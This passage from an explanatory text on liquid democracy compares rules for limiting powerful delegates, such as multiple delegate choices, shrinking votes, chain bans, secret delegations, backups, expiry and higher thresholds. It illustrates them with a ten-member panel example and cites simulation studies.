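Two names are enough to make a large difference in theory. In the random trees described earlier, where members name one person each, the expected largest weight grows at least as fast as t^d, for t members who each delegate with probability d. With two names, it grows only like

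log₂(ln t),

plus a bounded amount. If half the newcomers delegate and the group grows from 10,000 to a million, t^d rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The expression for two names rises from 3.2 to 3.8.

When a voter names two possible delegates, the vote reaches a heavy delegate only if both names lead to one. If delegates with at least five votes together hold a tenth of all votes, a single random choice leads to one of them 10% of the time, but two independent choices both do so only 1% of the time. The effect repeats at each higher weight, so very heavy delegates become extremely rare.

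Gölz and colleagues also simulated groups of 5,000. The benefit of giving two names remained nearly as large when members attracted delegations in proportion to their popularity (h = 1), and most of it remained when only some delegators gave two names. A third name added little. At h = 2 the benefit disappeared, because 99% of delegators chose the same popular person twice. Requiring two different names would partly fix this, but both could still lead to the same super-voter through chains of delegation. The method thus works best when members cannot see who is already popular.

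Finding the best assignment of votes to delegates is NP-hard, and Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues found a similar obstacle in a model where voting has costs. Keeping every weight below a limit is easy when each member accepts one delegate, but NP-complete when members may accept two. This matters little in practice, because Gölz and colleagues' exact method worked for groups as large as the biggest real systems, and a quick rule that gives each vote to the lighter of two delegates did almost as well. Choosing between the two delegates at random gave almost no benefit.

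The larger drawback is that the system's choice of delegates can decide the result. If D also accepts H, and E also accepts I, the system moves both votes away from C. That leaves C with three votes, G, H and I with two each, and J with one. The proposal now fails in a five-to-five tie, although nobody has changed their mind. Gölz and colleagues suggest assigning delegates before anyone casts a ballot, so that the operator cannot favour an outcome, and letting members vote directly if they dislike the assignment. These measures protect a public vote better than a small panel, where the operator can often guess how C and H will vote.

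### Shorter chains and shrinking votes

Another approach is to reduce a vote's value each time a delegate passes it on. Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2024), in *Optimizing Viscous Democracy*, study a version in which each step multiplies the vote by a factor α between 0 and 1:

weight = the sum of α^d over everyone whose vote reaches the delegate,

where d is the number of steps and the delegate's own vote has d = 0. At α = 1 this is ordinary liquid democracy, and at α = 0 only the ballots of direct voters count.

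At α = 0.5, C's weight is 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 0.25, or 2.75, and G's is 1.5. The proposal passes by 4.25 to 3. It fails if α is below about 0.24, because the delegated votes then carry too little weight to overcome the three direct ones.

Shrinking can help when one long chain would otherwise decide. Suppose a delegate at the end of a chain has seven of 13 votes, and two others have three each through direct delegations. If all three are right 70% of the time, so is the group, because the first delegate decides alone. At α = 0.5, the three weights become almost equal, any two delegates form a majority, and the group is right 78% of the time. But if the first delegate is right 95% of the time and the others 60%, shrinking lowers the group's accuracy from 95% to 82%.

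Armstrong and colleagues show that direct voting, ordinary delegation, and delegation in which votes lose weight as they are passed on can each be the most accurate, depending on the network. In simulations across many kinds of network, a greater loss of weight produced fewer super-voters and usually better decisions.

They acknowledge that the method breaks one person, one vote, and recommend it for tasks such as predicting a share price rather than for democratic votes. On the panel, A's vote would be worth a quarter of H's only because A trusted B to choose. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) also identifies a side effect, which is that delegating to someone is no longer equivalent to copying that person's delegation. A can double the value of their vote by skipping B and naming C directly. Members would therefore learn to delegate directly to well-known people.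 Shrinking does little to limit the power those people gain, since at α = 0.5 it only halves the value of each direct delegation.

Shrinking also partly duplicates a limit that chains already have, since a vote does not reach C if someone earlier on the chain votes directly. The formula for C's weight is the same one that Grossi and colleagues use for expected voting weight, with α in place of the chance that a delegator does not vote directly. In their model, a vote that does not reach C still counts because someone earlier on the chain has cast it, but with shrinking, part of the vote disappears. If members vote directly half the time and α is also 0.5, C's expected weight falls to about 1.8, although C would still cast ballots for four other people whenever none of them voted directly.

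Banning chains preserves the full value of each vote that counts. If B may not transfer A's vote, C casts four votes and the proposal passes by six to three. If A then names C directly, C again casts five. Grossi and Nitsche see it as a strength of chains that people can delegate to peers rather than public figures. DAOs have no chains and still have very powerful delegates. Accountability is a better argument for a ban than limiting concentration, since each delegator knows who will cast their vote.

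### Hidden delegations

Visible totals attract more delegations to people who are already popular, so a body can keep all delegations secret until the count. In Li and Pournaras's design, voters encrypt their choices and post them on a public ledger, such as a blockchain. All submissions have the same length, so observers cannot tell a delegation from a direct vote. The software splits each decryption key into shares and sends the shares to a committee, whose members release them after voting closes. Anyone can then decrypt the ballots and repeat the count.

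Hiding delegations improved results in a simulated version of the Aarau vote. Agreement with the result if everyone had voted averaged 83% when delegations were hidden. It fell to 76% when they were visible and h = 3, an extreme value at which most delegations went to whichever delegate gained an early lead.

If any four of the committee's seven shares can rebuild a key, four dishonest members can read the delegations early, and four members who withhold their shares can prevent the count. A vote buyer or a threatening employer can also order a voter to submit exactly once and check that they obeyed, since the ledger shows how often each address has posted.

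Keeping delegations secret changes the panel's count only if a delegate's popularity influenced someone's choice. If E picked C because others had, and would have picked H under secrecy, then secrecy leaves C with four votes and the proposal passes by six to four. Secret delegations also conflict with the plan to show members their assigned delegates before the vote. Members of a small panel already know who is respected, so secrecy helps them less than it would help a large public vote. They can simply give their delegations to the secretary in sealed envelopes.

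### Backup delegates and fallback ballots

Rules can also limit the damage when a powerful delegate does not vote. Li and Pournaras's system lets voters rank backup delegates and add a fallback ballot of their own. It uses the highest-ranked delegate who has a valid route to a ballot. If delegations form a loop, it moves one member to their next choice.

They tested this on real ballots from 20 local budget votes in Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, each with 6,000 to 96,000 voters. They simulated the delegations by having the less engaged half of voters delegate to the most engaged tenth, then having the 30% of delegates with the most delegated votes fail to vote. The table shows the average share of all votes that went uncounted.

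| What each delegator provides | Most popular 30% of delegates fail | Random 30% fail |
|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 26.4% | 17.6% |
| Ranked backups | 17.1% | not reported for these votes |
| Ranked backups and a fallback ballot | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The 3% loss assumes that delegates are a tenth of the voters, that 30% of them fail, and that every delegator submits a fallback ballot. Only the failed delegates then lose their ballots. If only half of delegators submit a fallback ballot, the loss is about 10%. Many would probably skip it, because filling in a complete ballot takes much of the work that delegation was supposed to save.

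Letting delegators name more than one person is an easier remedy. In the smaller Aarau simulation, 30.2% of votes went uncounted when each delegator named one person, but only 7.7% when everyone named three and nobody had a fallback ballot. Backups work less well if delegations are visible and popularity strongly influences whom people choose, because the second choice is then often another popular delegate who also fails. In five of the elections, at h = 1.5, 43% of votes were still lost with ranked backups, compared with 49% with a single delegate.

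On the panel of ten, C's absence turned a result of seven to three in favour into a defeat by two to three. If B had named G as a backup, D had named H, and E had left a fallback ballot in favour, only C's own vote would have been lost. A's vote would have followed B's to G, who would have cast four votes, and the proposal would have passed by five to four.

Backups do not reduce C's power when C votes, but they reduce what an outsider gains by keeping C away or having C disqualified, as long as the outsider cannot see the backups. If the list were public, a company could work out that removing C would send A's and B's votes to G, and decide whether that suited it. A fallback ballot can also go out of date when new evidence arrives, so a panel should let members revise theirs until voting closes.

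### Expiry dates

Delegations that lapse after a fixed time take votes away from delegates whose supporters have stopped paying attention. This rule is supported more by reasoning than by measurement, and its effect on concentration may be small. Suppose the leading delegate has 1,000 votes, other delegates have 3,000 between them and 1,000 people vote directly. The leader has 20% of the votes. If half of each delegate's votes expire, the leader has 500 of the remaining 3,000, or 17%. The share changes little because the other delegates lose votes too, but the number of votes cast falls by 40%, which could leave a decision without a quorum.

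Expiry is more effective against delegates who gained their support long ago, because members have to choose again and may choose someone else. A small panel can let delegations lapse after every meeting with almost no extra work. A public system would do better with a yearly reminder and different expiry dates for different members, so that many delegations do not lapse just before an urgent vote.

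### Higher thresholds for grave decisions

Requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes for a serious decision leaves everyone's voting weight unchanged, and may not help by itself. The panel's proposal would still pass under a two-thirds rule, because C and G cast seven of the ten votes. Anyone who wanted to buy the decision would need to pay only those two people. If the two-thirds rule were combined with the cap of three votes, C would have three votes, G two and five others one each, so at least four people would have to agree.

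A higher threshold also makes it easier to block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, anyone with four of the ten votes has a veto. If the panel needed two-thirds to halt a dangerous system, a developer could prevent the halt by winning over C alone. If it needed two-thirds to approve the system's release, C alone could block the release. A body should therefore require the higher threshold for the step that is harder to reverse, which for a dangerous system is usually its release. This causes more false alarms and lets a single delegate with many votes delay a safe system.

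Requiring a second majority can protect against super-voters more directly. A proposal then needs most of the votes and also the support of most people who cast a ballot. The panel's proposal has seven votes to three, but only two people cast ballots for it and three against, so it would fail. However, the rule would let H, I and J overrule seven members, five of whom chose to be represented, so it suits serious decisions better than routine ones.

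### Which rules suit which body

| Rule | Problem it addresses | Main weakness | Small expert panel | Body of states | Large public vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on votes | One delegate can decide alone | Allies and copied ballots | Yes, two or three votes each | Yes | Yes, with checks for linked delegates |
| One delegated vote each | Large blocs and chains | A preferred delegate may be unavailable | Yes | Yes, as in the Council | No, since half of all votes would have to be direct |
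| Several acceptable delegates | Votes pile up by chance or through chains | The operator's choice can decide the result | Only if members can object | No, since governments choose partners deliberately | Yes, with a published method |
| Shrinking votes | Long chains | Unequal votes | Only for forecasts | No | No |
| Ban on chains | Delegators do not know who casts their vote | Votes may go straight to famous people | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
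| Hidden delegations | Popularity attracts more delegations | Relies on a committee, and delegates cannot consult supporters | Little benefit | No, since governments must answer for their choice | Yes |
| Ranked backups | Absent or disqualified delegates | Do not reduce a voting delegate's power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fallback ballots | All chosen delegates fail | Extra work, and may be out of date | Yes | Yes | Optional |
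| Expiry | Forgotten delegations | Lower turnout | After each meeting | After each meeting | Yearly, on staggered dates |
| Higher threshold | Narrow majorities for grave decisions | Gives large delegates a veto | For releases, with a cap | For releases, with a cap | For releases, with a cap |
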